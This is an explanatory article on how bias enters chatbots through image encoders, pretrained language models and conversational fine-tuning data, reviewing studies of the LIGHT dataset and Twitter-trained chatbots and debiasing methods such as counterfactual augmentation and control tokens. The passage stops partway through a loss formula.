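# Inherited bias in dialogue systems: how conversational data, pretrained language models and image encoders shape what a chatbot says

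## How a conversational model is built and where bias can enter

A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a program that replies to people in ordinary language. The first ones followed hand-written rules. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in 1966, searched each message for keywords and used fixed patterns to turn it into a reply. Modern chatbots generate their replies word by word, from statistical patterns in very large collections of text and, increasingly, pictures. *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) rates bias as low in rule-based chatbots and high in those built on large language models. A programmer can read every sentence template in a rule-based chatbot before release, which is impossible with a trillion words of training text.

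Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes people of different groups, such as genders or races. Developers usually build a chatbot by joining parts that other people trained earlier, on other data and for other purposes, and then training the combined model somewhat further on conversations. Each part can carry social bias from the data it was trained on. Studies disagree on whether that bias reaches the chatbot's replies.

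### One reply about a photograph

Suppose a user sends a photograph of a person in hospital scrubs and asks what the person does for a living. The system replies, "She looks like a nurse."

The photograph first enters the image encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors, or lists of numbers. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, cut pictures of 224 by 224 pixels into squares 14 pixels wide, so that one picture becomes 256 vectors. What the vectors capture depends on the encoder's training data, so bias can enter here, before any dialogue is written. Shuster, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue*, built a chatbot called Multi-Modal BlenderBot and tried two encoders for it, one trained on nearly a billion public images and then on the labelled collection ImageNet, and the other on the annotated photographs of Visual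 Genome. CLIP, a widely used family of encoders, learned to match images with their captions. If the captions for pictures of women in scrubs mostly contain the word "nurse", and those for pictures of men more often contain "doctor", the vectors will differ accordingly.

A language model cannot use these vectors directly, because its inputs are vectors that stand for words and pieces of words (tokens). A connector maps the image vectors into the same space as the token vectors. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard connector as small, often a single linear projection or a two-layer network. Developers usually train it on captioned pictures, then on questions and answers about pictures. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) used 558,000 captioned images for the captioning step. A connector has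 few weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but it affects which features of the picture reach the language model.

The pretrained language model then receives the picture's vectors and the user's question as one sequence, and computes a probability for every possible next token. After "She looks like a", it might give "nurse" a probability of 0.6 and "doctor" 0.25. The system picks a token, appends it and repeats the calculation. The 2.7-billion-weight language model in Multi-Modal BlenderBot was trained on 1.5 billion Reddit comments before it was trained on any images. Such a model can link "she" with "nurse" from text alone, which makes it harder to tell how much bias comes from the image encoder, discussed below.

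The last step is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller dataset that makes the parts behave as a conversational partner. Shuster and colleagues used four sets of text conversations and Image-Chat, a dataset in which crowdworkers, each assigned a style such as "Happy" or "Sad", discussed 200,000 images. Fine-tuning data are tiny compared with the Reddit comments, but they resemble the chatbot's eventual replies far more closely. Newer assistants are often trained on text from other models as well. The Kimi Team used its own earlier models to generate candidate replies for *Kimi K2.5* (2026), so biases in those models could pass to the new one. Users can also add bias if a system keeps learning after release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016, became abusive, and was offline within a day.

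Developers who combine these parts choose which weights to keep training. Shuster and colleagues froze the image encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, and trained the connecting projection and the whole language model. Ramos and colleagues froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector. In *Kimi K2.5*, the encoder and the language model were trained together on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports that experiments comparing frozen and updated encoders have given mixed results. A frozen encoder produces the same vectors as before, including any biased associations in them, though the trainable parts downstream may learn to disregard some of this information.

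### Two meanings of bias and a paired test

A dialogue system can be biased in two ways, which need to be measured separately. It can make more mistakes about one group than about another, which Ramos and colleagues call demographic disparity. It can also link a group with certain words or roles more than the facts warrant, which they call spurious correlation.

A paired test can measure both. It compares the replies to two inputs that differ only in a group marker (a word, a name or a face). Ordinary photographs of women and men don't meet this condition because they differ in more than gender. Ramos and colleagues cite earlier work in which gender correlated with average colour and pose in picture collections.

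Suppose someone edits 200 hospital photographs to make two versions of each, one showing a woman and the other a man, with the same clothes, pose and background. A badge identifies the person as a doctor in 100 of the pairs and as a nurse in the other 100. Two systems are asked what the person's job is, and both always answer "doctor" or "nurse".

| Invented results | Doctors identified correctly | Nurses identified correctly | All correct answers | Answered "nurse" |
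|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, women | 70 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| System A, men | 95 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| System B, women | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 80% | 50% |
| System B, men | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 90% | 50% |

System A is right equally often about women and men, so its quality gap is zero. But it answers "nurse" 25 percentage points more often for women, although half of the people in each group are nurses. System B answers "nurse" equally often for both groups, but it makes twice as many mistakes about women as about men, split evenly between the two jobs. A developer would have to check both accuracy and how often each system answers "nurse" to catch both problems.

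Published studies often compress such gaps into one figure. For unequal quality, Ramos and colleagues divide each group's score by the sum of all groups' scores, which gives a share p for each group, and compare the shares with the equal share q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

For System B, the shares are 0.8/1.7 = 0.471 and 0.9/1.7 = 0.529, q is 0.5, and the result is about 0.0017. For System A, the result is zero. A figure like 0.0017 is hard to interpret by itself, and the ten-point gap behind it is much easier to grasp, but the measure lets a researcher rank many models or handle more than two groups.

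For association there is a measure that needs no reply at all, only an encoder that can compare pictures with text. The researcher gives the encoder a description without any group word, takes the k pictures that match it best, and compares each group's share among them, f, with its share in the whole collection, f′:

MaxSkew@k = the largest value of log(f / f′) over all groups

If women make up half of the collection and 125 of the 200 best matches for "a nurse", the value is log(0.625/0.5), or 0.22. Researchers average this value over many descriptions.

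### From the component to the reply

The 0.22 is upstream bias, which is bias measured in a pretrained component before it becomes part of a dialogue system. System A's 25-point gap is response bias, which is measured in the replies of the finished system. Bias transfer is the claim that upstream bias causes response bias after further training.

Bias amplification is a different comparison again, between a model's output and its training data. Suppose that the answers in System A's training data were "nurse" for 55% of the women and 45% of the men, with equal numbers of each. The replies, at 62.5% and 37.5%, have widened the imbalance by 7.5 points on each side. Ramos and colleagues use a general form of this sum, directional bias amplification, in which the baseline is the reference answers to the same questions:

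BiasAmp = average of s · [P(answer given group, in the replies) − P(answer given group, in the data)]

The score is an average over every combination of group and answer, where s is +1 if the combination appears in the data more often than expected by chance and −1 otherwise. In the example, each of the four combinations contributes 0.075, so the score is 0.075. If the data had already been split 62.5% to 37.5%, the score would be zero even though the replies would be just as lopsided, so a model can be biased without amplifying the bias in its data.

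Suppose that System A's encoder has the skew of 0.22 towards women for "nurse", and its replies have the 25-point gap in the same direction. This doesn't yet show that the encoder's skew caused the gap. The encoder could correctly indicate that the photograph shows a woman, and the language model could then produce the gap through the link between women and nursing that it learned from text. The fine-tuning conversations could also have caused it. All of these parts learned from material that people produced, much of it from the web, and the same stereotypes appear throughout that material, so one would expect matching biases in the encoder and the replies even if the encoder's bias had no effect on the replies.

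To find out what an encoder contributes, Brown and colleagues trained their own models from scratch. Comparing two assistants already on the market would not isolate the encoder's effect, because published models differ in data, architecture, training stages and computing power all at once.

To test whether an encoder's bias transfers to the chatbot, a researcher can build the system twice, using two encoders whose upstream bias differs and keeping the language model, the connector's design, the training data and the training settings the same. The researcher then runs the same paired test on both versions. If the gap is 25 points with one encoder and 10 with the other, the choice of encoder accounts for 15 points. If the gap is 25 points with both, the difference between the encoders didn't affect it, though a bias they share could still contribute. Retraining the connector from another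 random starting point will also change the gap slightly, so a single comparison proves little, and the researcher needs repeated runs or many encoders.

Ramos and colleagues worked this way with ten CLIP encoders, using the same frozen language model (Microsoft's Phi-3) and the same training data for each connector. They chose the ten from a suite of 29 because their general accuracy was similar, between 60% and 65%, and their bias varied. Similar accuracy matters because a poor encoder causes errors of every sort, which a researcher could mistake for the effect of bias. But such encoders can also differ in size and in the amount of data used to train them. A stricter test would reduce a measured bias in one encoder and leave the rest of it unchanged. Researchers can apply the same reasoning to any other part, for example by swapping the language model or the conversations while keeping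 the encoder.

Developers can try to reduce bias at several points. They can change the data, for instance by counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of the training examples with "he" and "she" exchanged. They can add a debiasing objective, a term that penalises a measured form of bias, to the loss that training minimises. They can alter or replace the image encoder so that its vectors carry less of an unwanted association. They can also intervene at generation by filtering replies or by setting a control token, a label that the model learned in training to associate with some property of the reply.

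Which of these is worth the effort depends on which components pass their bias on to the chatbot. If System A's language model produces the 25-point gap on its own, perfecting the image encoder would not narrow it.

### Separate encoders in 2026

Most current systems that handle pictures still use a separately trained encoder, as Brown and colleagues found in November 2026, but the exceptions are no longer marginal. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, describes both designs within one family of models. Four of the five sizes have a separate image encoder with 150 or 550 million weights, frozen during pre-training. The fifth, the 12B model, has no separate encoder. It takes in squares of 48 by 48 pixels through a single matrix multiplication with 35 million weights, and it was trained from scratch that way. Moonshot AI's Kimi models moved in a similar direction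 within the year. The encoder of *Kimi K2.5* started from SigLIP, an existing encoder, whereas Kimi K3's was trained from scratch together with the language model. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) falls between these designs, with a pretrained encoder but pictures and text mixed throughout pre-training.

| System | Image encoder | Does a bias measured in the encoder beforehand still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, four sizes | Separately trained, frozen in pre-training | Yes, provided later stages leave it frozen too |
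| Kimi K2.5 | Started from SigLIP, then updated with the language model | Only as a description of the starting point |
| Kimi K3 | Trained from scratch with the language model | There is no earlier encoder to measure |
| Gemma 4 12B | None | There is no encoder to measure |

In the last two rows, the distinction between upstream and response bias no longer fits the image encoder, and developers cannot swap in a less biased encoder from elsewhere unchanged. To learn where a bias comes from, a researcher would have to alter the training data and train again, which takes far more computing power than fitting a new connector. Developers may well accept this, because Brown and colleagues found that, with total computing power held equal, an encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model answered questions about pictures about as well as a pretrained one. They tested visual question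 answering and language skills but did not measure social bias.

These models may still contain something like an image encoder. Harwath and colleagues gave Gemma 4 12B the same photographs with a matching caption, with mismatched captions and with no caption. The internal vectors for the picture hardly changed with the text up to layer 12 of 48, then diverged quickly. Researchers could therefore measure associations at layer 12 much as they do in CLIP. But those twelve layers would be harder to replace than a separate encoder, because they also process the user's words.

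A model trained from scratch can still inherit bias. In native multimodal pre-training, a model learns from text and pictures together from the start. According to *More Than Seeing* (2026), the training loss counts only errors in predicting text, so the model learns about pictures by predicting the words that go with them. Those words increasingly come from other models. Brown and colleagues trained every encoder and language model themselves for their main comparisons, but the captions for the joint training on pictures and text came from Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an existing vision-language model. If that model too readily calls women in scrubs nurses, the new model will learn from those captions.

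## A role-playing dataset with too few women: LIGHT

The conversations used for fine-tuning are the easiest component to inspect, because there are few enough for people to read. In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) traced gender bias from one such dataset, LIGHT, into the replies of a chatbot trained on it, and tried three ways of reducing the bias. Jack Urbanek and colleagues introduced LIGHT in 2019. It contains about 11,000 conversations in which crowdworkers play characters in a medieval fantasy world.

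### Six datasets compared

Dinan and colleagues chose LIGHT after an audit of six dialogue datasets. They used an existing list of gendered words, such as "king", "she" and "mother", to count the gendered words in the training data and calculate what share were male.

| Dataset | Male share of the gendered words | Gendered words, as a share of all words |
|---|---|---|
| LIGHT | 73.4% | 0.94% |
| Reddit | 69.76% | 1.32% |
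| Wizard of Wikipedia | 65.9% | 0.076% |
| Daily Dialog | 59.04% | 1.02% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 53.45% | 2.07% |
| ConvAI2 | 50.05% | 1.28% |

LIGHT has the largest male share of gendered words, but Reddit, the usual source of pretraining data for chatbots at the time, is less than four percentage points behind. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) later used their own word list to measure a mixture of web pages, news and Wikipedia articles. Their score of 0.216 is the distance of the male share from one half, so about 71.6% of the gendered words were male. A developer who avoided medieval fantasy could still start from text with a similar imbalance.

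### Characters, personas and dialogues

Crowdworkers built LIGHT in stages. They first invented characters, such as "farmer" or "witch", and wrote a persona for each, a short description in the first person. Workers were then paired, and each received a character with its persona. The two wrote a conversation between their characters, so they saw any bias in the characters and personas as they wrote.

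Dinan and colleagues asked annotators to label each character's gender from its persona. Of 1,877 characters, 258 were male, 159 were female and 1,460 had no stated gender, or about 1.6 male characters for every female one. Annotators may have assumed a gender for some personas that didn't give one, which could widen the gap. ConvAI2, whose crowdworkers also wrote from personas, had 1,048 male and 1,109 female characters.

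The gender imbalance is greater in the personas than in the cast. The personas contain 1,238 references to men and 439 to women, nearly three to one. One reason is that many female characters are defined only by their relation to a man. For example, the persona of the king's "chief wife" covers her husband, her father and her sons.

Dinan and colleagues give an example of bias passing from a persona into a dialogue. A wife whose persona has her cooking and cleaning for her husband meets a merchant. The merchant talks about money and where to set up a booth, while she talks about dust and how long the room will take to clean, until the merchant suggests that they both do their jobs. Neither character uses a gendered word, so this bias would not show up in the count in the table above.

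A search for offensive content would probably miss it too. Three annotators read every persona. The researchers removed the personas that at least one annotator flagged, just over 2% of the total, and the dialogues based on them. No annotator flagged the chief wife or any of the other wives and mothers whom Dinan and colleagues give as examples of biased personas.

### From the data to the replies

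The chatbot was small by present standards, with about 88 million weights. Dinan and colleagues pretrained it on 2.2 billion examples from Reddit to predict the next comment in a thread, and then fine-tuned it on LIGHT. They tested it on LIGHT conversations it had not seen, comparing its next line with the one the crowdworker had written. They grouped the test examples by the gendered words in the human reply: 61% of replies had none, 27% had only male words, 8% had only female words and 5% had both.

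When the only gendered words in the human reply were female, 78% of the gendered words in the model's replies were male. In one conversation, just after a character introduced herself as Abigail, the model produced "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

Amplification compares a model's output as a whole with its training data, so the study's best-known number, 78%, doesn't quite measure it. If we weight the four groups by size and assume that replies are about equally long in each, roughly 88% of the model's gendered words were male. The same calculation for the human replies gives 73.5%, almost exactly the share in the training data, so the approximation seems sound. By this estimate, the model raised the male share by about 14 points.

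A likely cause is beam search, the method Dinan and colleagues used to pick the model's words. It keeps the five most probable partial replies at each step and outputs the best one at the end. If "king" is somewhat more probable than "queen" in most situations, beam search will produce "king" in nearly all of them.

An appendix lists two further models that help show how much of this came from LIGHT and how much from Reddit. They are apparently the Reddit model before any fine-tuning and the same model fine-tuned on ConvAI2. This comparison is close to the component swap described earlier, since the pretrained model stays fixed and only the conversations change.

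| Conversations used for fine-tuning | Male share where the human reply had only female words | Male share where the human reply had no gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| None (Reddit only) | 53% | 74% |
| ConvAI2 | 52% | 71% |
| LIGHT | 78% | 88% |

Fine-tuning on LIGHT added 25 points in one group and 15 in the other, so these conversations clearly increased the model's bias. Fine-tuning on ConvAI2, which has an even split between male and female words, hardly changed the bias the model already had after training on Reddit. This evidence is suggestive at best, because all three models replied to LIGHT conversations, which are full of kings and knights, and each figure comes from a single trained model.

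A bigger problem with the 78% is that a replication got 42%. In *[Re] Reproduction and Extension of "Queens are Powerful too"*, Eaton and Naghavi (2022) used the same pretrained model, with settings supplied mostly by Emily Dinan. Their model used only female gendered words in 30% of its replies and only male ones in 20%. They suggest that they may have stopped training at a different point, since their models' replies matched the human ones better than the original models' did, or that the two teams may have counted different words. Eaton and Naghavi used a list of 1,049 gendered words, and they suspect that the original team used a list of 421 that it had made for swapping words. Their result tables give no male share for the human replies, so it is unclear whether their model amplified the imbalance. These differences affect the estimated size of the amplification, but not the finding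 that LIGHT is imbalanced.

### Three remedies

The first remedy was counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). A program swapped the gendered words in a copy of every dialogue, using a list of word pairs.

In an invented example, one character asks, "Who taught you to fight, my son?" and the other replies, "My father did, before he served the king." The copy has "Who taught you to fight, my daughter?" and "My mother did, before she served the queen." Together, the two versions mention fighting equally often with fathers and with mothers. They still pair "son" with "father" and "daughter" with "mother", so a model trained on both can match the gender of its reply to the conversation. CDA breaks the link between gender and everything else, as intended. It would also turn the wife's persona into that of a husband who cooks and cleans for his wife.

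The second remedy was to pay people to rewrite each gendered persona for the opposite gender, turning a king into a queen and changing the relatives to match. This balances the numbers but keeps any sexist descriptions, so Dinan and colleagues also commissioned new characters. They showed workers an example persona, a woman who explores unknown lands, and asked for strong and diverse descriptions without stereotypes. The workers still created three times as many men as women, and the researchers discarded the men. With the 2,629 characters added by both methods, the dataset had 646 female and 608 male characters.

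Crowdworkers then wrote 507 new dialogues for the balanced cast, with instructions to assume that men and women are equal in this world. The dialogues contain 6,658 utterances, about 6% of the original dataset's size.

The third remedy adds a control token to the training input. Before training, a program checks each human reply against the word lists, assigns it to one of the four groups described above, and adds that group's token to the end of the conversation so far. In the example, "My father did, before he served the king" gets the token for male words only, and its swapped copy gets the token for female words only. If the answer had been "An old soldier did", it would have gotten the token for no gendered words. Whoever runs the chatbot can later choose the token. Shuster and colleagues later used control tokens in Multi-Modal BlenderBot.

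### What the remedies changed

Dinan and colleagues trained one model with each remedy and one with all three. The last column below shows the F1 score, which measures, from 0 to 100, how much the words in a model's reply overlap with those in the human reply.

| Model | Gendered words where the human used none | Male share, human used only female words | Male share, human used only male words | Male share, human used both | F1 |
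|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50.7% | – |
| No remedy | 2.37% | 78.0% | 90.3% | 80.1% | 11.42 |
| CDA | 0.88% | 56.2% | 68.6% | 58.0% | 11.62 |
| New personas and dialogues | 2.76% | 72.1% | 86.4% | 86.5% | 10.44 |
| Control tokens | 0.14% | 2.7% | 98.1% | 45.9% | 11.38 |
| All three | 0.14% | 7.1% | 97.9% | 50.9% | 11.99 |

The new personas and dialogues did little by themselves. Dinan and colleagues write that every method improved on the untreated model, but adding this material alone produced more gendered words where none were called for, a higher male share in the last group, and the lowest F1 score in the table. Eaton and Naghavi found that leaving the new material out of the combined model made almost no difference. The F1 score fell from 15.56 to 15.31, and the other measures changed by about two points at most. Hiring people to write ten times as many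 dialogues as the 507 collected might have been worth the effort, but nobody has tried it on LIGHT.

CDA lowered the male share by about 22 points in each of the three groups where the human reply had gendered words. It did so partly by making gendered words rare. They made up 0.9% to 1.4% of the model's words, compared with 4% to 7% of people's words in those three groups. Weighted as before, the overall male share fell from 88% to about 68%. The swapped copies had balanced the LIGHT training data, so something else must explain why the share isn't closer to 50%. The Reddit pretraining and the male characters in the test conversations are two possible causes.

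The combined model looks much better than the others, and its replies also seemed less offensive. A classifier trained to detect offensive language flagged 14.25% of the untreated model's replies, 13.0% of the human replies and 10.37% of the combined model's. The researchers did not run this check on each remedy separately, so it is unclear which one helped.

Dinan and colleagues also had crowdworkers chat with the untreated model and with the combined model, which was always set to use no gendered words, and collected 100 conversations with each. Evaluators then compared conversations in pairs. They found it harder to guess the speaker's gender from the combined model's lines, a statistically significant difference, and found the two models about equally engaging. Engagement was worth checking because a model can avoid gendered words by giving bland replies.

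### Knowing the answer in advance

For each test conversation, the models with control tokens, unlike the others, received the label of the human reply they were supposed to match. A model that has learned to follow the labels will get the gender right whether or not it can infer it from the conversation. The last two rows of the table therefore mostly show that the labels work. Eaton and Naghavi confirmed this when they found that their combined model's male share was about 2% in the female-only group.

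With the correct labels, about 75% of the combined model's gendered words are male, by the same rough calculation as before, compared with 73.5% in the human replies. The model uses gendered words about as often as the untreated model, but in more suitable places. The remedy removed the amplification but reproduced the dataset's imbalance, as one should expect from a model given the dataset's own labels.

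In actual use, there is no human reply to take a label from, so the developer has to choose the label. Dinan and colleagues also tested the combined model with the same label for every conversation.

| Label used throughout | Gendered words in the replies | Male share | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gendered words | 0.1–0.2% | 25–82% | 11.61 |
| Only male words | 6.3–7.2% | 96–98% | 10.6 |
| Only female words | 4.8–5.8% | 7–16% | 10.57 |
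| Both | 8.8–9.6% | 49–55% | 9.79 |

The ranges cover the four groups of test conversations. The label for both kinds of words gives an even split, but nearly one word in ten is gendered, and the F1 score falls well below the untreated model's. The label for no gendered words does not lower the F1 score, partly because most human replies in LIGHT have none. It is the practical choice, but the resulting chatbot almost never mentions a woman or a man.

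### Word lists and stereotypes

The study uses lists of gendered words both to measure bias and to reduce it. CDA swaps the listed words, the control tokens depend on them, and the score counts them, so none of the three accounts for a word that isn't listed. Dinan and colleagues point out that their lists lack "hag" and "wench", both common in LIGHT. A reply that called a woman a hag, with no listed words, would therefore count as free of gendered words.

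The problem is general, because researchers almost always measure bias in text with word lists of this kind, as van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022) note in *[Re] Badder Seeds*. Görge and colleagues found that some published lists include "nurse" as a female word, which builds the stereotype into the measurement, and that others include animals such as "cow" and "bull". When they checked a widely used list of 222 gender pairs by hand, they kept only 171. With their own list, adding words beyond the 30 most frequent barely changed the measured imbalance of a large text collection. However, a list that is good enough to measure imbalance can still miss the most important insults.

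Counting gendered words also misses stereotypes expressed without them, like the wife's conversation about dust. And a model can mention more women without changing what it says about them. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), whose title gives its conclusion, covers ten recent language models that each wrote 7,950 stories about people in 106 occupations. Women typically made up between 65% and a little over 80% of the characters. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations and men in only five. By Dinan and colleagues' measure, these models would have a female bias.

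A paired test would have come closer to the question. It would give the chatbot the same persona and conversation twice, once for a wife and once for a husband, and compare what it says about work, money or cleaning. Dinan and colleagues did not do this. They showed that a developer can control how often a chatbot uses male and female words, but their evidence on stereotypes is limited to the examples they quote. Asking evaluators directly about sexism worked less well than asking them to guess the speaker's gender, so the researchers relied on the guesses. However, a speaker whose gender is hard to guess may still say sexist things about wives.

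### Better counterfactuals

CDA lasted longer than the rest of this work, and researchers soon used it as a baseline for other methods, including on chatbots trained on Twitter and Reddit. But a program that swaps words without regard to context produces sentences that nobody would write. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, found that a popular version produced text in which a man called Memory had a "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". The program's word list lacked "herself", so another man was "teaching herself some Python". The word "her" is also hard to swap, because it corresponds to "his" in some sentences and "him" in others. If a program changes "she" to "he" but leaves "Abigail" alone, the copy is confusing and the name still reveals the original gender.

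Tokpo and Calders trained a language model to write the swapped version instead. They had no correct pairs to train it on, so they made some by repairing the output of ordinary CDA. One model marked words that were improbable in their context, such as "Spinster", and a second replaced them. A third discarded sentences whose gender had not changed. They then trained the language model on the repaired pairs, adding a loss term that penalised it when the output's gender stayed the same.

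The generator was tested on short biographies and online comments. One measure was perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily. For the biographies, the generator scored 59.7, against 59.8 for word swapping that also changed names and 72.8 for word swapping that did not. For the comments, the figures were 92.8, 109.5 and 104.6 respectively.

The generator's sentences were more fluent but not clearly better at reducing bias. Tokpo and Calders trained classifiers on the augmented texts and compared their true positive rates for men and women. They had deliberately made both datasets more biased so that any effect would be easier to see. For the biographies, the gap fell from 0.105 to 0.045 with word swapping and to 0.043 with the generator. For the comments, it fell from 0.940 to 0.021 with word swapping and to 0.039 with the generator. A chatbot might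 respond differently from these classifiers.

A generator can also make mistakes that a word list cannot. In one of their examples, Amy has a bachelor's degree in nursing. Ordinary CDA changes her name to Frank and the degree to a "Spinster of Nursing", which is absurd but harmless. The generator gives Frank a master's degree. If this happened regularly, the copies would teach a model that men are better qualified.

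Other counterfactuals are grammatical but have too little context, or are too implausible, to resemble the text a model learned from. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) blame this for CDA's damage to a model's general language ability. They swapped the words as usual, then had a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, rewrite each sentence with more context. Finally, they removed the 30% of sentences whose meaning the model being debiased was most uncertain about.

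They scored the models on StereoSet, a set of sentences with alternative completions. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a stereotyped completion above one that contradicts the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it ranks a meaningful completion above a meaningless one.

| Training | BERT, stereotype score | BERT, language score | GPT-2, stereotype score | GPT-2, language score |
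|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| Context-aware CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 56.13 | 75.25 |

Ordinary CDA improved BERT's bias score by 1.4 points but lowered its language ability score by more than 11, which is too large a loss for so small a gain. The new version avoided nearly all of that loss, but its advantage in bias was only about one point, and on a second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, ordinary CDA did slightly better for GPT-2. The new version also uses another language model to rewrite part of the training data, which may add that model's own stereotypes.

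Görge and colleagues tried to limit this risk by giving the language model only small tasks, such as choosing a replacement word and checking the grammar of the result. They left sentences about politics and history alone, because a swap often makes them false. Their pipeline also removed strongly worded stereotypes. They then fine-tuned several models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, on the cleaned text, but the models did not consistently score better on tests of bias.

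## Chatbots trained on Twitter and Reddit

Researchers could give instructions to the people who wrote LIGHT's dialogues for them. Many other chatbots of that period learned from conversations on Twitter and Reddit, and nobody can pay crowdworkers to rewrite millions of those. In 2020 and 2021, researchers therefore tried to remove bias during training, with debiasing objectives. Their models were very small by present standards, but several of the problems they ran into have come back in tests of newer ones.

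### One word changed in a tweet

In *Does Gender Matter?*, Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2020) trained two chatbots on about 2.5 million Twitter exchanges, each with one message and one reply. The generative chatbot writes its reply word by word, while the retrieval chatbot picks the best match from a store of 500,000 tweets. Neither contains a pretrained language model. The generative chatbot started with word vectors trained elsewhere, but the retrieval chatbot learned its word vectors from the Twitter data, so its bias comes only from that data.

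To test the chatbots, Liu and colleagues took messages from a second Twitter collection and swapped the gendered words in them ("he" for "she", "dad" for "mom") to make 300,000 pairs. In response to a pair of messages about somebody's cute laugh and smile, the retrieval chatbot called the man "the sweetest" and the woman "kinda evil". Most swaps change only gender, but a few change more, such as "governor" to "matron".

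For race, they swapped standard English for African American English: "this" became "dis", "the" became "da" and "very good" became "supafly". Unlike the gender test, which changes the person the message is about, this test changes how the user writes and mentions nobody's race. Replacing single words also imitates the dialect poorly, because it has its own grammar. A chatbot that reacts badly to "supafly" may be reacting to slang.

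Liu and colleagues call a chatbot fair to groups A and B, on a measure M, if its replies have the same average score for both:

E[M(D(C_A))] = E[M(D(C_B))]

Here C_A and C_B are the two versions of a message, and D(C) is the chatbot's reply to C. The study used four measures. Diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, averaged with the same ratio for two-word sequences, so repetitive replies score low. Politeness depends on the share of replies that a classifier flags as offensive. For sentiment, VADER, a standard tool, scores each reply from −1 to 1, and only scores above 0.8 or below −0.8 count. The last measure uses word lists to count career and family words in the gender test and pleasant and unpleasant words in the race test.

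| Replies to messages about | Men, generative | Women, generative | Men, retrieval | Women, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 0.193% | 0.190% | 3.18% | 2.42% |
| Offensive replies | 36.8% | 40.1% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Strongly positive replies | 2.62% | 2.53% | 11.68% | 10.88% |
| Strongly negative replies | 0.71% | 1.15% | 1.86% | 1.96% |
| Career words per 1,000 replies | 3.4 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
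| Family words per 1,000 replies | 21.6 | 35.1 | 137.8 | 146.6 |

Every difference in the table either fits a familiar stereotype or puts women at a disadvantage. Apart from diversity, Liu and colleagues tested each one with the statistic

Z = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / √(s_A²/n + s_B²/n)

where x̄ is a group's average score, s² its variance and n the number of pairs. Only the gap in career words for the generative chatbot was not significant. But with 300,000 pairs, a gap of a quarter of a percentage point in offensive replies would already be significant, so the sizes tell us more. Changing "he" to "she" raised the share of offensive replies by about three points in each chatbot. That is a real effect, but the generative chatbot was already offensive in 37% of its replies about men.

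In the race test, the dialect spellings raised the share of offensive replies from 26.1% to 27.1% in the generative chatbot and from 12.4% to 16.4% in the retrieval chatbot. Unpleasant words became 66% more frequent in the generative chatbot's replies and 39% more frequent in the retrieval chatbot's. However, the list of unpleasant words includes "sick" and "ass", which are often harmless in casual writing, and a retrieval chatbot that is given a message with "dis" is likely to pick tweets in a similar style.

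### Making "he" and "she" the same word

Inside such a model, each word has an embedding, the vector that represents it. The debiasing objective in *Does Gender Matter?* penalises the distance between the embeddings of paired words:

L = L_original + k · Σ ‖e_w − e_w′‖

L_original is the usual loss for predicting the human reply, and the sum runs over all word pairs on the list. The constant k, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.5, sets the weight of the penalty. Training moves "he" and "she" towards the same point, and once they reach it, the chatbot cannot tell the two versions of a message apart.

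The gender gaps in the generative chatbot duly disappeared. It gave offensive replies to 22.98% of the messages about men and to 22.98% of those about women, and the other measures matched just as exactly. (With CDA, a gap of 1.5 points in offensive replies remained.)

This result is much weaker than it looks, because the test swaps the same words that the penalty has merged. A chatbot that receives the same input twice will give the same reply, however prejudiced that reply may be. The penalty also doesn't affect signs of gender that aren't on the list, such as names. It also removes distinctions that a sensible reply needs, so a message about a sick boy can get a reply that calls him "she".

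### Separating "actress" from "jealous"

In *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, much the same team (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) looked for a way to keep those distinctions. They accept that replies about men and women may reasonably differ in words that merely fit the person's gender, such as "actress". But when one of their chatbots received a message about someone who longed to step onto a sports court, it replied that a man would be "a great guest" and that a woman was "a little jealous". They want to remove differences like this one while keeping those like "actress".

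They began by collecting examples they regard as unbiased. They took all utterances that contained male words or female words but not both, and discarded any that were offensive, strongly positive or strongly negative, or contained career or family words. This left 288,255 utterances from Twitter and 57,598 from Reddit.

They trained an autoencoder on these, a network that compresses an utterance into a vector and then reconstructs it. The vector has two parts, with 200 numbers for gender and 800 for everything else. Small classifiers called discriminators predict the gender from each part, and the autoencoder is trained to make this easy from the gender part and impossible from the rest. Another pair of discriminators predicts the remaining words of the utterance, which should be possible only from the larger part.

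The chatbot comes last. It writes a reply, the autoencoder splits the reply into the two parts, and two new discriminators guess whether the message was about a man or a woman. The chatbot's loss is

L = L_original + L₁ + L₂

L₁ = −log p(g | gender part)

L₂ = Σ p(g′ | rest) · log p(g′ | rest)

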